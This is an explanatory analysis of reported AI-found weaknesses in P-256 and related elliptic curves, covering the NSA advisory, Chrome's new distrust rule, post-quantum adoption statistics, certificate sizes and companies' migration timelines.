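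The quantum estimates explain much of the hurry in the spring, but they can't explain the December statement, because they were eight months old by then and every signatory had had time to respond to them. When Cloudflare moved its deadline forward again, to 2027, it cited AI-accelerated research, not a new quantum estimate.

There may be newer estimates that nobody has published. Aaronson had warned that people who estimate the resources needed for Shor's algorithm would at some point stop publishing their results, to avoid helping adversaries. According to Ivezic, Bas Westerbaan of Cloudflare quoted that warning in April and added, "That point has now passed indeed." If he is right, the lowest known estimate could be below 10,000 qubits, the lowest published as of spring 2026.

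## Outside analysis of which algorithms are affected

The government and the AI companies have not named the algorithms that the withheld findings weaken, so outsiders searched the NSA's December 2 instructions for clues. Many suspected that elliptic curves of about 256 bits, especially P-256, are affected. Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, made this argument that afternoon, and much of the later analysis responds to it.

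### Valsorda's inference from the NSA's list

Valsorda began by arguing that the AI companies had found a classical attack rather than a quantum one. The NSA had called the threat significant, and he reasoned that a new quantum algorithm would not be a significant threat without great progress on a machine to run it, which the agencies did not mention. The NSA's choice of stopgaps supports his conclusion, since a quantum computer that could break P-256 would soon break P-384 and RSA as well.

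He then turned to the NSA's examples of algorithms to look for, which cover P-256 and every other elliptic curve except P-384 and P-521. The examples also include EdDSA, whose most common version, Ed25519, uses Curve25519. X25519, the key agreement method usually paired with ML-KEM in hybrids, uses the same curve. Curve25519 and P-256 have different equations but are almost the same size.

Pairing-based cryptography, another of the examples, can combine thousands of signatures into one. Valsorda points out that most of these systems also work in a group of about 2^256 points, including BLS12-381, despite the larger number in its name. The remaining examples, DSA and some old Diffie-Hellman groups, don't use curves, and most internet software has already abandoned them.

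The examples don't include RSA, which the NSA accepts as a stopgap alongside P-384. Valsorda therefore reads the whole document as an instruction to "get off 256-bit elliptic curves". He thinks these curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", and that RSA and P-384 might be fine for now.

### Would the list look the same without an attack?

Hurst trusts Valsorda's judgment but is less sure that the list points to an attack. Older NSA guidance already specified P-384 or 3072-bit RSA, so Hurst would expect the same choices in December even if nobody had found anything new. Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software made much the same objection on the day of the advisory. According to int08h's summary, Kobeissi argued that the NSA dropped P-256 a decade ago, so its absence now is weak evidence of a new break.

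People have drawn conclusions from this absence before. Someone asked why the NSA was rejecting P-256 for key agreement in *Why is the NSA deprecating p256 ECDHE?*, an older thread on the forum of the certificate issuer Let's Encrypt. One person replied that military systems simply have higher requirements, and that an agency asking for 3072-bit RSA would naturally ask for a 384-bit curve too.

The sizes of the algorithms on the list allow a further test. If the NSA had chosen its examples because of an attack on 256-bit curves, larger curves should have escaped. They did not:

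| Algorithm | Usual security level | Covered by the NSA's examples? | Accepted as a stopgap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-256 | 128 bits | Yes | No |
| Ed25519 | 128 bits | Yes | No |
| Ed448 | 224 bits | Yes | No |
| Brainpool-P512 | 256 bits | Yes | No |
| P-384 | 192 bits | No | Yes |
| RSA-3072 | 128 bits | No | Yes |
| RSA-2048 | 112 bits | No | On some old equipment |

*ECCFROG522PP* (Duarte Melo and Buchanan, 2025) lists Brainpool-P512 and Curve448, the curve used by Ed448, among the standard options for higher security. Valsorda calls Ed25519 the only form of EdDSA in NIST's specifications, but NIST's signature standard also includes Ed448. Nobody has suggested that these curves are weaker than P-384. They do not meet the NSA's requirements because, according to Hurst, the agency never put them on its approved lists.

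That explanation fits the bottom row less well. RSA-2048 is not on the approved lists either, and by the usual measure it is weaker than P-256. Garrett found it odd that the NSA's examples include small curves but not small RSA keys, and odder that a footnote makes an exception for RSA-2048 but not for P-256. He considered two possible reasons, that P-256 has become weaker than RSA-2048, or that the NSA knows of no software that can use P-256 but not P-384 and so saw no need for an exception.

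Garrett offers a version of the second explanation, based on his experience with hardware. He writes that most security chips more than a couple of years old support only RSA-2048 and P-256. An operator who cannot replace such a chip needs an exception for one of the two, and the NSA may have picked RSA because it was tidying up its rules for curves. The NSA also introduces its examples with "e.g.", so it never claimed that they were complete. Valsorda's and Hurst's conclusions are about equally plausible from the NSA's text alone.

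### Schneier's source

In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote that the advisory at first surprised him. He would have expected AI to threaten the post-quantum algorithms more than the old ones, because cryptographers have studied the new ones for less time. He found the explanation in the list of algorithms to look for, and he quoted Valsorda's analysis at length. He thought somebody had significantly weakened elliptic curves at their current sizes, but "almost certainly" not enough to expose working systems.

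He published the post at 7:25 am on December 3 and kept adding to it. In the last addition, he wrote that he had "just heard from a reliable source that ECC P-256 was broken". He said that he did not know the details, "and they matter", but that other things were safe "for now". He also reminded readers that cryptographers use "broken" differently from other people.

Schneier doesn't say how the source knew. The account would be valuable if the source had attended a briefing, but would add nothing to Valsorda's post if the source was a colleague persuaded by it. Schneier has been in the field for decades and presumably asked, so the account deserves some weight, even though it is secondhand and comes from one unnamed person.

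The report also covers less than Valsorda's inference if taken literally, because it names only P-256. Every elliptic curve has its own constants, and the NSA has never explained where it got the starting value it used to generate P-256's. An attack that exploited something peculiar to P-256 would not affect Curve25519 or secp256k1, the curve that protects bitcoin, but one that worked on any curve of that size would threaten all three. By December 4, int08h had found that P-256 was the only curve people named consistently, although one anonymous source had also named Curve25519. Garrett thinks it is reasonable to suspect all three if the weakness is general.

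### What "broken" can mean

Schneier explains that cryptographers call an algorithm broken if it is weaker than expected, whether or not anyone can use the weakness against a working system. Keyfactor, which sells certificate-management software, informally ranks cryptographic research by consequence. Failed attacks rank lowest, followed by attacks on close variants of the real system, such as Anthropic's work on AES with some rounds removed.

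Pairing-based cryptography has already had a break in Schneier's sense. In 2016, Taechan Kim and Razvan Barbulescu published a better method for solving a problem these systems rely on, and the estimated security of one popular 254-bit curve fell from 128 bits to about 100. No wave of forged signatures followed, and old systems stayed in use while designers moved to bigger curves, including BLS12-381.

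The analysis of P-256 starts with the best known general attack, Pollard's rho method. The attacker knows the starting point G and the public key Q, which equals kG, and wants to find k. A computer calculates points of the form aG + bQ, keeping a record of a and b, until two different combinations happen to give the same point. Suppose the curve has only 101 points, and 5G + 3Q equals 12G + 9Q. Then 5 + 3k and 12 + 9k must leave the same remainder when divided by 101, and the only k that works is 83.

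A classical search for collisions solves the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem on P-256 in about 2^128 steps, the square root of the curve's roughly 2^256 points. So few steps are enough because collisions appear early, for the same reason that two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday. In 2009 a team in Lausanne used about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles to solve the problem on a 112-bit curve, which takes about 2^56 steps.

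The table below is an illustration that assumes a machine performing 10^18 steps a second. Only the first row describes a known attack.

| Steps to find one P-256 key | Time on the imaginary machine |
|---|---|
| 2^128 (best known attack) | About 10^13 years |
| 2^112 (hypothetical) | About 160 million years |
| 2^100 (hypothetical) | About 40,000 years |
| 2^80 (hypothetical) | About two weeks |

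Cryptographers would count all three hypothetical attacks as breaks, but only the attack of 2^80 steps would threaten users soon. An attack of 2^100 steps could still expose secrets that must be kept for 75 years, because a machine a thousand times faster would need only 40 years to complete it.

Today's largest supercomputers would fall well short of the imaginary machine's speed, because each step adds two points, which takes hundreds of ordinary operations or more. But Bitcoin miners, using specialized chips that can only compute hashes, have together reached about 10^21 hashes a second, or 2^80 in twenty minutes. A determined government could plausibly build similarly specialized hardware to take 2^80 steps on a curve.

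The number of steps matters, but int08h also asks what an attacker needs besides the public key. If the attack requires many signatures from one device, for example, a key that signs rarely is much safer than one that signs constantly. If it requires a giant table, the attacker must do a huge computation once but can then attack one key after another, because everyone who uses P-256 uses the same curve. The worst case is an attack that needs only the public key and also works on Curve25519 and pairings.

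The NSA's acceptance of P-384 loosely limits how the attack can behave. Suppose, as an illustration, that an attack reduced the work of finding a key from the square root of the number of points on the curve to the cube root. P-256 would fall from 128 bits of security to about 85, and the imaginary machine would find a key in a year and a half. P-384 would fall from 192 bits to 128, the level P-256 was supposed to have. An agency that knew of such an attack could sensibly tell people to abandon P-256 but still accept P-384 for a few years. The public guidance fits this kind of attack well, but it is also consistent with there being no attack.

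### Chrome's new rule

Google's actions are better evidence than the NSA's list. On December 3, Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that Chrome will stop trusting certificate issuers' P-256 keys on March 15, 2027. Visitors to a website whose certificate depends on such a key will then see a full-page warning. Google also "strongly" encouraged websites to move their own keys away from P-256 and to adopt hybrid key agreement against "emerging attacks".

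Hurst's explanation doesn't account for Google's decision. Google suggested that issuers ideally follow the NSA's older list, CNSA 1.0, but a browser maker enforcing that list would also reject RSA-2048. According to Garrett, Chrome will continue to trust issuers' RSA-2048 keys, so Google singled out P-256, which should be the stronger of the two. Garrett calculated that issuers had only until the end of the following week to switch, because certificates issued later would still be valid in March. Mozilla, which did not sign the joint statement, also announced a move away from P-256.

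Google probably had more to act on than the public hints available to everyone else. A company doesn't normally threaten to show its users warning pages because of a blogger's inference, and at least one report lists Google among the companies that had been talking to the NSA about the relevant mathematics since the summer.

Garrett also tried to infer a range for P-256's strength from Chrome's rules. If Google trusts issuers' RSA-2048 keys but not their P-256 keys, P-256 is probably now weaker than RSA-2048. If Google still lets individual websites use P-256 but not RSA-1024, P-256 may be stronger than RSA-1024. That would put P-256 between 80 and 112 bits on the usual scale. The imaginary machine would need two weeks at 80 bits and 160 million years at 112 bits.

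The lower limit is less certain than the upper one. An attacker who forges an issuer's signature can impersonate any website, while one who breaks a website's own key can impersonate only that site. Google may accept a weak key on a single site for a while to avoid blocking a large part of the web, so its tolerance is weak evidence of how difficult an attack would be.

Garrett has long advised companies to keep the keys that identify their laptops in security chips, many of which can't use P-384. He estimates that extracting a key from such a chip costs tens of thousands of dollars at most. If an attack on P-256 costs more than that, a P-256 key in the chip is still safer than a P-384 key on the disk. If it costs less, the P-384 key on the disk is safer. Garrett writes that he has "no idea whatsoever" how much such an attack costs.

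### RSA and Prince's wider warning

Matthew Prince of Cloudflare told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. Constantin (2026), in *Prince*, compared this advice with Valsorda's narrower reading. Prince had been briefed, while Valsorda worked from public documents, so Prince's mention of RSA can't simply be dismissed.

The NSA had also heard from the discoverers, however, and it still accepts 3072-bit RSA for new root certificates, which software may trust for many years. That would be reckless if the agency knew of a practical attack on RSA. Google's continued trust in RSA-2048 suggests that it doesn't know of one either. Wang, citing the *Financial Times*, writes that the discovery does not affect RSA. In SMBlog, Steven Bellovin infers from the NSA's acceptance of RSA that AI has made no progress on factoring, or conceivably that somebody has proved that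 factoring is hard. The first suggestion needs qualifying because Google DeepMind's agents had already reduced the resources needed to attack outdated 1024-bit keys.

Prince's advice is easiest to defend as a planning rule, because organizations have to replace both systems anyway. It is also some evidence that the withheld findings include an attack on RSA, but what the NSA and Google are willing to trust is stronger evidence that they don't.

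### Bolder theories

orthonormal (2026), in *NSA urges post-quantum cryptography ASAP*, took the advisory as "pretty strong" evidence that AI had shown factoring, the elliptic-curve problem or both to be in P. P is the class of problems for which the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If breaking a curve took, say, the tenth power of its length in bits, moving from P-256 to P-384 would multiply the work by about 58 and add fewer than six bits of security. P-384 would then be a poor stopgap. orthonormal allows that a proof might exist without a usable algorithm, in which case the NSA's advice would make more sense, but nothing in the guidance requires so dramatic an explanation.

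Wang suspects instead that the NSA had known of a weakness in 256-bit curves since 2015 at the latest, and that AI companies have now rediscovered it. The agency's previous list, Suite B, included P-256. CNSA 1.0, which replaced Suite B in 2015, required 192 bits of security from elliptic curves but only 128 from RSA. The NSA also told suppliers still using RSA not to spend much on moving to curves. Wang argues that the attack did not surprise the NSA, since the agency would otherwise have had little reason to be confident, after only a few weeks, that the attack would not soon improve enough to reach P-384.

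Others had the same suspicion long before AI was involved. In an older article that the blog Coltons Point Times reposted, the cryptographer Matthew Green warned that even modest, sustained progress by the NSA's mathematicians would put elliptic curves at risk, starting with P-256. Wang says that Alfred Menezes, who co-wrote a paper on the 2015 change, has similar suspicions today.

Most of this has more ordinary explanations. Suite B used P-256 for information up to the Secret level and P-384 for Top Secret, so an agency that wanted one standard for everything would naturally keep the stronger curve. The NSA said it brought RSA back because old systems were lasting longer than planned. The discoverers could have told the agency how the computation their attack requires grows with the size of the curve, which would explain its apparent confidence in P-384. It also accepts P-384 only until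 operators can move to PQC.

Soghoian writes that only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA knew. The answer would matter greatly to anyone whose messages the agency may have recorded over the past decade, but it would not change which algorithms are suspect, because Wang and Valsorda both start from the belief that 256-bit curves are weak.

### Reports since December 5

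Anthropic and OpenAI did not confirm any of this in their December 5 statement. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the two companies did not say whether the mathematics behind bitcoin's signatures was affected. The same day, the blogger Zvi wrote in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026) that some people were using the word "cracked", which was wrong to the best of anyone's understanding.

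The most specific report came on December 7. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026), unnamed sources told *The New York Times* that Anthropic had found a flaw in elliptic-curve cryptography in October and that OpenAI had largely reproduced it in November. If so, the two companies "separately found" much the same weakness. The site labels the story a rumor, a category it uses for reports from credible outlets that rely on unnamed sources. A day later, Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic discover cryptographic flaw with AI* (2026) added that exploiting the flaw does not require a quantum computer, but this short article appeared after the *Times* report and may not be independent of it.

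The reports agree, but they may share a few origins. Schneier had read Valsorda before hearing from his source, and that source could also have spoken to the *Times*. Google's decision is the evidence least likely to be based on the other reports, because it places a real burden on Google's users and on certificate issuers. Together, the reports and Google's decision make it likely that a classical attack has substantially weakened P-256. The evidence that Curve25519 and bitcoin's curve are affected is weaker, because it depends on the attack being a general one. None of the reports gives the number of bits lost, and it can't be worked out from the NSA's wording.

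NIST may soon provide better evidence. Soghoian reports that it is reviewing the old standards and plans to publish a faster timetable for retiring them. Its 2024 draft would keep P-256 fully approved for five years longer than RSA-2048. If the new timetable retires P-256 first, NIST will have confirmed the main inference without describing an attack. If it makes every date earlier by the same amount, Hurst's reading will be more plausible, and Google's choice will need another explanation.

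The companies could answer more of this question without publishing their method. An outside cryptographer could pick random points on a 160-bit curve and ask the companies for the private number behind each one. The best known attack would take about 2^80 steps to find each number, while the hypothetical cube-root attack described above would take about 2^53. Anyone could check the answers on a laptop in a fraction of a second.

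## Measured adoption and the companies' own migration dates

On the web, the migration that the eight companies recommend is well advanced for key agreement and has barely begun for signatures. About 73% of the connections people make to Cloudflare's network use post-quantum key agreement, GeekRadar reports, but those connections still use classical certificates to prove which website the visitor has reached. In October, MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, found a similar split among vendors, which were shipping key agreement while signatures lagged, according to *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* (Ivezic, 2026).

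### What the 73% counts

Cloudflare publishes this share on its statistics site, Radar. The chart, *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide*, counts encrypted web (HTTPS) requests, so one visit to a page with forty images can count dozens of times. The share was 29% at the start of 2025 (InfoQ, 2025), 52% near the end of that year (Cloudflare, 2025), and over 65% in April 2026, when Cloudflare (2026) announced its 2029 deadline.

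Growth has slowed since then. The share rose by about 13 points in the four months to April and by at most 8 in the eight months that followed. The remaining users presumably have old phones and browsers, which get updates slowly or never.

In 2022, Cloudflare enabled post-quantum key agreement for every website it serves, so growth in the share of traffic using it has since mainly followed browser updates. Traffic to a bank that uses Cloudflare counts toward the 73% even if the bank has not started its own migration. The figure therefore gives a good idea of how much web traffic is protected from being recorded today and decrypted later, but it is a poor measure of how many organizations have started to migrate.

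It also leaves out bots. TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) gives Radar's figure for all requests, bots included, as 57.3% for July to September, up from 32.0% a year earlier. Bots made 35.5% of the requests. If between 65% and 73% of human requests had post-quantum protection in those months, only about 29% to 43% of bot requests did. Bots include search crawlers and the programs that one company's computers use to fetch data from another's. Browser makers don't update those programs, so someone else has to, and the figure for bots is probably closer to the state of most companies' own software.

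All Radar figures cover only Cloudflare's network. TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) points out that they are shares of requests, not websites, and that Cloudflare has little presence in China. The figures exclude office networks, payment terminals and the keys used to check software updates.

### From Cloudflare to the bank

The 73% figure covers only the connection from the browser to Cloudflare. The browser can't detect what kind of key agreement protects Cloudflare's second connection, to the bank's own server (the origin).

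In February 2026, Cloudflare began publishing the share of its customers' origin servers that support X25519MLKEM768, the hybrid of the curve X25519 and ML-KEM-768, as it announced in *Bringing more transparency to post-quantum usage, encrypted messaging, and routing security* (2026). It scans the servers every day. This chart counts servers, whereas the other chart counts requests. A server with ten visitors a day counts as much as one with ten million, so multiplying the two percentages would not give the share of traffic that is protected all the way. A server may also support the hybrid without using it. Cloudflare has since added a feature, which it describes on one of its Radar pages, that detects what each origin supports and prefers a post-quantum connection where possible.

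Cloudflare had not finished upgrading its own network either. In August, it listed key agreement between its data centers as work in progress and signatures there as "Not yet". But it had deployed ML-DSA for connections to origin servers, according to its documentation. Signatures are easier to upgrade on these connections because Cloudflare and its customer control both ends and don't have to wait for browsers.

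### The bytes in one secure connection

Post-quantum keys and signatures are larger than the ones they replace. The sizes below are in bytes, and the two elliptic-curve entries for certificates exclude a few bytes of encoding overhead.

| What one side sends | Elliptic curve | Post-quantum |
|---|---|---|
| Browser's value for key agreement | 32 (X25519) | 1,184 (ML-KEM-768) |
| Server's value for key agreement | 32 (X25519) | 1,088 (ML-KEM-768) |
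| Public key in a certificate | 64 (P-256) | 1,312 (ML-DSA-44) |
| Signature | 64 (P-256) | 2,420 (ML-DSA-44) |

In a hybrid key agreement, the two sides exchange both classical and post-quantum values, so they send a total of 2,336 bytes instead of 64. This happens only once per connection.

Signatures add more because there are several. The bank's server typically sends its own certificate and one for the intermediate, the working key the issuer used to sign the bank's certificate. The browser already has the root certificate used to verify the intermediate's. Each certificate the server sends contains a public key and a signature. The bank's certificate usually also carries two signed timestamps from public logs, which record new certificates so that anyone can spot a fraudulent one. Finally, the server signs the current exchange, bringing the total to five signatures and two public keys.

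With P-256 throughout, the five signatures and two public keys take up 5 × 64 + 2 × 64 = 448 bytes. With ML-DSA-44, they take up 5 × 2,420 + 2 × 1,312 = 14,724 bytes. The increase of 14,276 bytes is over six times what key agreement adds. Including key agreement, the total for one connection would grow from 512 bytes to about 17,000. ML-DSA-44 is the smallest version of ML-DSA. With ML-DSA-87, which the NSA requires for national security systems, the same five signatures and two public keys would take up about 28,000 bytes.

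The server has to send most of the 17,000 bytes before the page can begin to load. On a new connection, a server usually sends about ten packets, or 14,600 bytes, and then waits for the browser to confirm that they arrived. The ML-DSA signatures and keys alone exceed that limit, and the server must also send its key-agreement value and the text of the certificates. The connection therefore needs an extra round trip, which takes perhaps a few hundredths of a second to a nearby server and a quarter of a second to another continent.

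Large website operators care about delays of that size. *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026) explains that Google Trust Services, the certificate issuer Hurst founded, chose P-256 because its signatures are small and quick to check. Engineers expected a quantum computer to break P-256 and P-384 together, so the larger curve seemed to add bytes without any benefit. Their reasoning was sound for quantum attacks, but they did not account for a classical attack that might break P-256 first.

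Signature size is also a problem outside web pages. Many servers that handle DNSSEC, the signed lookup of internet addresses, try to keep each answer within about 1,232 bytes so that it fits in one packet. A single ML-DSA-44 signature is nearly twice that size. Cloudflare's *1.1.1.1 now supports post-quantum DNSSEC, all 2,420 bytes of it* announces that the company's public lookup service can now check such signatures despite their size.

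NIST is considering nine more algorithms, which may lead to smaller signatures. Cloudflare argues for using ML-DSA in the meantime because it is the best signature algorithm available now. The case for waiting was stronger when the only expected threat was a quantum computer still some years away.

### Merkle Tree Certificates

Browser makers and certificate issuers plan to avoid most of the extra bytes with a new design, Merkle Tree Certificates. An issuer puts many certificates into one shared log and signs the log once, instead of signing each certificate separately.

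Suppose the log has eight records. The issuer hashes each record to get its fingerprint. It then hashes the fingerprints in pairs to get four, and repeats this to get two and then a single fingerprint at the top. To prove that record 3 is in the log, the bank's server sends the fingerprint of record 4, the joint fingerprint of records 1 and 2, and the joint fingerprint of records 5 to 8. The browser combines these with the fingerprint of record 3 and checks that the result matches the fingerprint at the top. Nobody knows how to make a forged record produce the same result.

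Eight records need three fingerprints, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log with a million records needs 20 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. The server also sends its 1,312-byte public key and a 2,420-byte signature on the current exchange, for a total of 4,372 bytes, less than a third of the 14,724 in the old design. This total fits easily into the first ten packets.

The saving depends on the browser already having the signed top of the log, which it would download separately and reuse. Browsers that don't have it can use a standalone version, according to GeekRadar. In Cloudflare's design, the issuer and another trusted party both sign the log, so a standalone version with two ML-DSA-44 signatures would need about 9,200 bytes.

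Chrome will support these certificates, and Google is working with issuers to make them available "very early next year". Google says most other major browsers have also announced support. Cloudflare has finished a pilot with Chrome and aims to be ready to issue free certificates by the end of March 2027. Ferreira (2026), in *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears*, describes the plan as replacing TLS certificates in 2027. That description is too strong for the web as a whole, because Cloudflare still needs approval before Chrome will trust its certificates, and its deadline covers only its own products.

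### The eight companies' dates

The signatories are at very different stages. The table lists some of what each has deployed and still has to do, along with its own target date.

| Company | Deployed | Still to do | Target date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Hybrid key agreement for AWS Secrets Manager | Replace P-256 in 27 of its 62 elliptic-curve issuing certificates | Unclear |
| Anthropic | No list in its December 5 statement | Its own systems | First half of 2027; critical systems earlier |
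| Apple | ML-KEM in Safari and iMessage | Post-quantum certificates in Safari | Unclear |
| Cloudflare | Hybrid key agreement for every website it serves; ML-DSA to origins | Certificates for visitors; signatures inside its network | End of 2027 (was 2029) |
| Google | Hybrid key agreement in Chrome, Android, Gmail and its cloud | Post-quantum certificates; its own issuer's P-256 keys | 2029, some parts earlier |
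| Microsoft | Post-quantum TLS features in Windows | Certificates, which were in a pilot in October | 2029 (was 2033) |
| OpenAI | No list in its December 5 statement | Its own systems | First half of 2027; critical systems earlier |
| Oracle | ML-KEM and ML-DSA in Java since version 24 | Programs have to start using them | Unclear |

Three of the eight, Cloudflare, Anthropic and OpenAI, set new overall dates after December 2. Google kept its 2029 date, but wrote in *Moving to post-quantum cryptography* that it would speed up parts of its plan and was still evaluating where else to do so. One part now has a date, Chrome's deadline of March 15, 2027, for certificate issuers' P-256 keys.

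Microsoft announced its 2029 target on June 30, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft ускоряет внедрение постквантовой криптографии* (2026). *Cloudflare Joins Google* gives Microsoft's earlier target as 2033. THE Journal's *Microsoft Accelerates Quantum-Safe Security Timeline* (2026) attributes the change to progress in quantum computing and new federal requirements, although Irei also lists Microsoft among the companies that moved up their deadlines over fears of AI. Given the June date and THE Journal's explanation, the 2029 target is not evidence of how Microsoft judged the withheld findings.

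Microsoft's post-quantum certificates are at an early stage. In October, *Post-quantum authentication* (Randolph, Ahmad and Goodley, 2026) urged organizations to start testing and presented a pilot program for doing so. Windows users got new post-quantum options for TLS in November, according to Microsoft's *Preparing for a Post-Quantum Future with TLS in Windows*, which recommends them for protecting long-lived data and preparing certificates.

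The target dates of Amazon, Apple and Oracle are unclear, but all three have deployed some post-quantum cryptography. Positive Technologies' *Cisco, Meta, and AWS join the push against post-quantum risks* (2026) describes Amazon's hybrid protection for connections to Secrets Manager, a service that stores customers' passwords and keys. Amazon makes some upgrades automatically and leaves others to customers, so even if it gave a firm date, customers could not tell from that date when their own systems would be safe.

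The available dates cover different things. *Google Targets 2027 for First Major Post-Quantum Security Milestone* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Google Cloud plans to deal with the risk from recorded traffic in 2027 and has wider goals that run through 2028. *Google Cloud sets 2029 roadmap for quantum-safe shift* (Mitchell, 2026) treats 2029 as a deadline for customers to test the new controls. Google's caption to the roadmap describes efforts that "converge in 2029, and extend beyond it".

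Anthropic and OpenAI have the earliest dates but depend heavily on others, since both run their models in clouds that belong to other signatories. If Google and Microsoft finish in 2029, an AI company can finish in June 2027 only if the cloud companies upgrade the services it uses before the rest, or if it counts only the parts it controls. Neither company has explained which it means.

Cloudflare's plan is the easiest to check because it includes intermediate steps. In April, according to Help Net Security, the company planned to support ML-DSA on connections to origins by mid-2026, post-quantum certificates for visitors by mid-2027, and post-quantum signatures in its products for corporate networks by early 2028. It now supports ML-DSA on connections to origins. Under the new plan, the visitor certificates are due about three months earlier, and the work on corporate network products must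 also be finished in 2027.

That schedule is tight even for a specialist. Cloudflare began preparing in 2019 and will have taken eight years if it meets the new deadline. In September, 15 months before that deadline, it was still building an AI tool to find all the cryptography in its own code (*Using AI to chart a course for our post-quantum migration*, 2026). Most organizations have less expertise and haven't begun an inventory of their cryptography.

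### Why key agreement went first

The main reason to begin with key agreement was to protect recorded traffic, but key agreement was also the easier part to migrate. A browser and a server can start using ML-KEM as soon as both have the software, without approval from a certificate issuer or auditor.

Adopting a new signature algorithm takes more steps. Certificate issuers need new software and new versions of the tamper-resistant hardware that holds their keys. The CA/Browser Forum, where issuers and browser makers agree on rules, has to allow the algorithm, and auditors have to check that issuers comply. Then browsers have to accept the new certificates and, much later, refuse the old ones. In April, according to *Cloudflare Joins Google*, Cloudflare expected this to take "years, not months", and in December it gave itself 13 months to complete its own part.

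Google and Cloudflare had already reversed the order of priority in the spring, before anyone reported the withheld findings. According to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare fast-tracks post-quantum rollout as new research puts encryption on notice* (2026), Cloudflare did so because it considers forged credentials the greater danger once a quantum computer seems close, since they let an attacker straight into a system.

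The value of each key to an attacker supports the same conclusion. Modern connections use a new key each time, so an attacker whose quantum computer takes a week to break a key could read 52 recorded sessions in a year. With the same computing time, the attacker could instead forge updates from 52 software makers. Sharon Goldberg of Cloudflare adds that attackers prefer the cheapest method that works, and that exploiting an unpatched fault or getting an employee to click on a malicious link is usually cheaper than using a quantum computer.

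### What a classical attack would change

If somebody had a practical classical attack on P-256, ML-KEM would not protect the customer in the café from an impostor. The attacker could recover an issuer's private key from its public key and sign a false certificate for the bank. The customer's browser would accept the certificate and complete a post-quantum key agreement with the attacker. The attacker could then open another connection to the bank and relay messages between it and the customer, and the visit would still count toward Cloudflare's 73%.

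Hurst counted how much of the web depends on P-256 issuers. Chrome trusts 340 issuing and root certificates with P-256 keys, which belong to eight of the 43 companies in its program. By his count, about 23% of all unexpired website certificates depend on one of these 340; Google's count is 25%. Google Trust Services accounts for 15.2 of the 23 percentage points. Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer, isn't affected because it uses P-384.

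Those percentages understate the danger. Most issuers in a browser's list can issue certificates for any website, so a bank with an RSA certificate from an unaffected issuer would still be exposed if browsers trusted even one P-256 issuer that an attacker could imitate. The attacker would also need timestamps from the public logs, and would have to either forge them or leave a public record of the false certificate. When Chrome stops trusting P-256 issuers on March 15, it will protect its users from this attack on every website at once, including those whose owners have done nothing.

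Chrome can set such an early date because a bigger curve adds few bytes. A P-384 key or signature is 96 bytes, 32 more than its P-256 equivalent. Changing the intermediate's key and the issuers' two signatures on the certificates adds 96 bytes to a connection, whereas ML-DSA-44 would add more than 14,000. Issuers can deploy this stopgap within the 102 days Google gave them.

Signatures are easier to upgrade where one company controls both ends. Eleven days before the NSA's warning, Google changed the key Chrome uses to verify settings it downloads from the company, according to Cubbins (2026) in *Google quietly added a quantum-proof lock to Chrome*. That would put the change around November 21, after AI companies had begun talking to the NSA. Cubbins describes the change as rushed. The timing suggests that Google already thought some signatures couldn't wait, though it had planned to replace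 its old signatures by 2029 anyway.

### Haste and delay

Chrome's deadline gives certificate issuers little room for mistakes, because they have to switch keys in December to avoid replacing certificates again in March. Hurst notes that most operations teams are in a change freeze then, avoiding changes to important systems because an outage would be especially costly.

Some issuers are better prepared than others. SSL.com has four intermediate certificates on P-256 and 48 on larger curves, so it can mostly move customers to keys that already work. All nine of Google Trust Services' elliptic-curve intermediates use P-256, so it has to create new ones or issue from an RSA key. If an issuer gets this wrong, visitors will see a full-page warning on otherwise working websites. Hurst expects most websites to change over at an ordinary certificate renewal, without anyone noticing.

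Even the easier part of the migration has caused failures. When Chrome turned on post-quantum key agreement by default in 2024, some connections broke because the browser's opening message no longer fit into one packet, which a few servers and firewalls couldn't handle. Engineers had expected such problems, and a gradual rollout let them find the faulty equipment. A company that changed all its systems in one weekend would discover its faulty equipment only when normal work resumed.

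Turning off the old algorithms is riskier than adding the new ones. As long as a server accepts both, an attacker who can break the old ones may be able to force a connection to use them, which is called a downgrade attack. But a server that refuses the old ones locks out every customer with an old phone. Help Net Security reports that browser makers have two partial answers for websites: the public certificate logs and "PQ HSTS", a proposal that would let a browser remember that a website supports post-quantum connections and refuse weaker ones from it later. After turning off the old algorithms, an organization also has to change every password and access token those algorithms once protected, and each change could lock somebody out.

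The harm from delay is harder to see. Unlike an outage, which can be fixed, a session recorded without post-quantum protection stays exposed. Delay in replacing signatures does no harm until an attack is ready, but it could then do a great deal at once, with no time left to get replacements through the long chain of issuers and auditors.

Because of this difference, some changes should come sooner than others. There is little reason to delay hybrid key agreement, since it adds little overhead, software makers have tested it on a large scale, and an administrator can turn it off if something breaks. Keys that devices will trust for ten years should also be addressed early. An ordinary website certificate expires within months, so its owner can usually wait for the issuer to offer a post-quantum replacement.

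Migrating a whole organization is more likely to take years than months. *Cloudflare Joins Google* cites research that puts a full migration at five to seven years for a small company, eight to 12 for a medium-sized one and 12 to 15 or more for a large one. Its author, Marin Ivezic, runs a company that sells help with such migrations, so he has no commercial reason to understate their difficulty. By the cited figures, a small company that started this month would finish between 2031 and 2033, and a large one no earlier than 2038. If a classical attack on P-256 becomes practical in the next few years, most organizations will have to rely on stopgaps such as P-384 for at least some of their systems.

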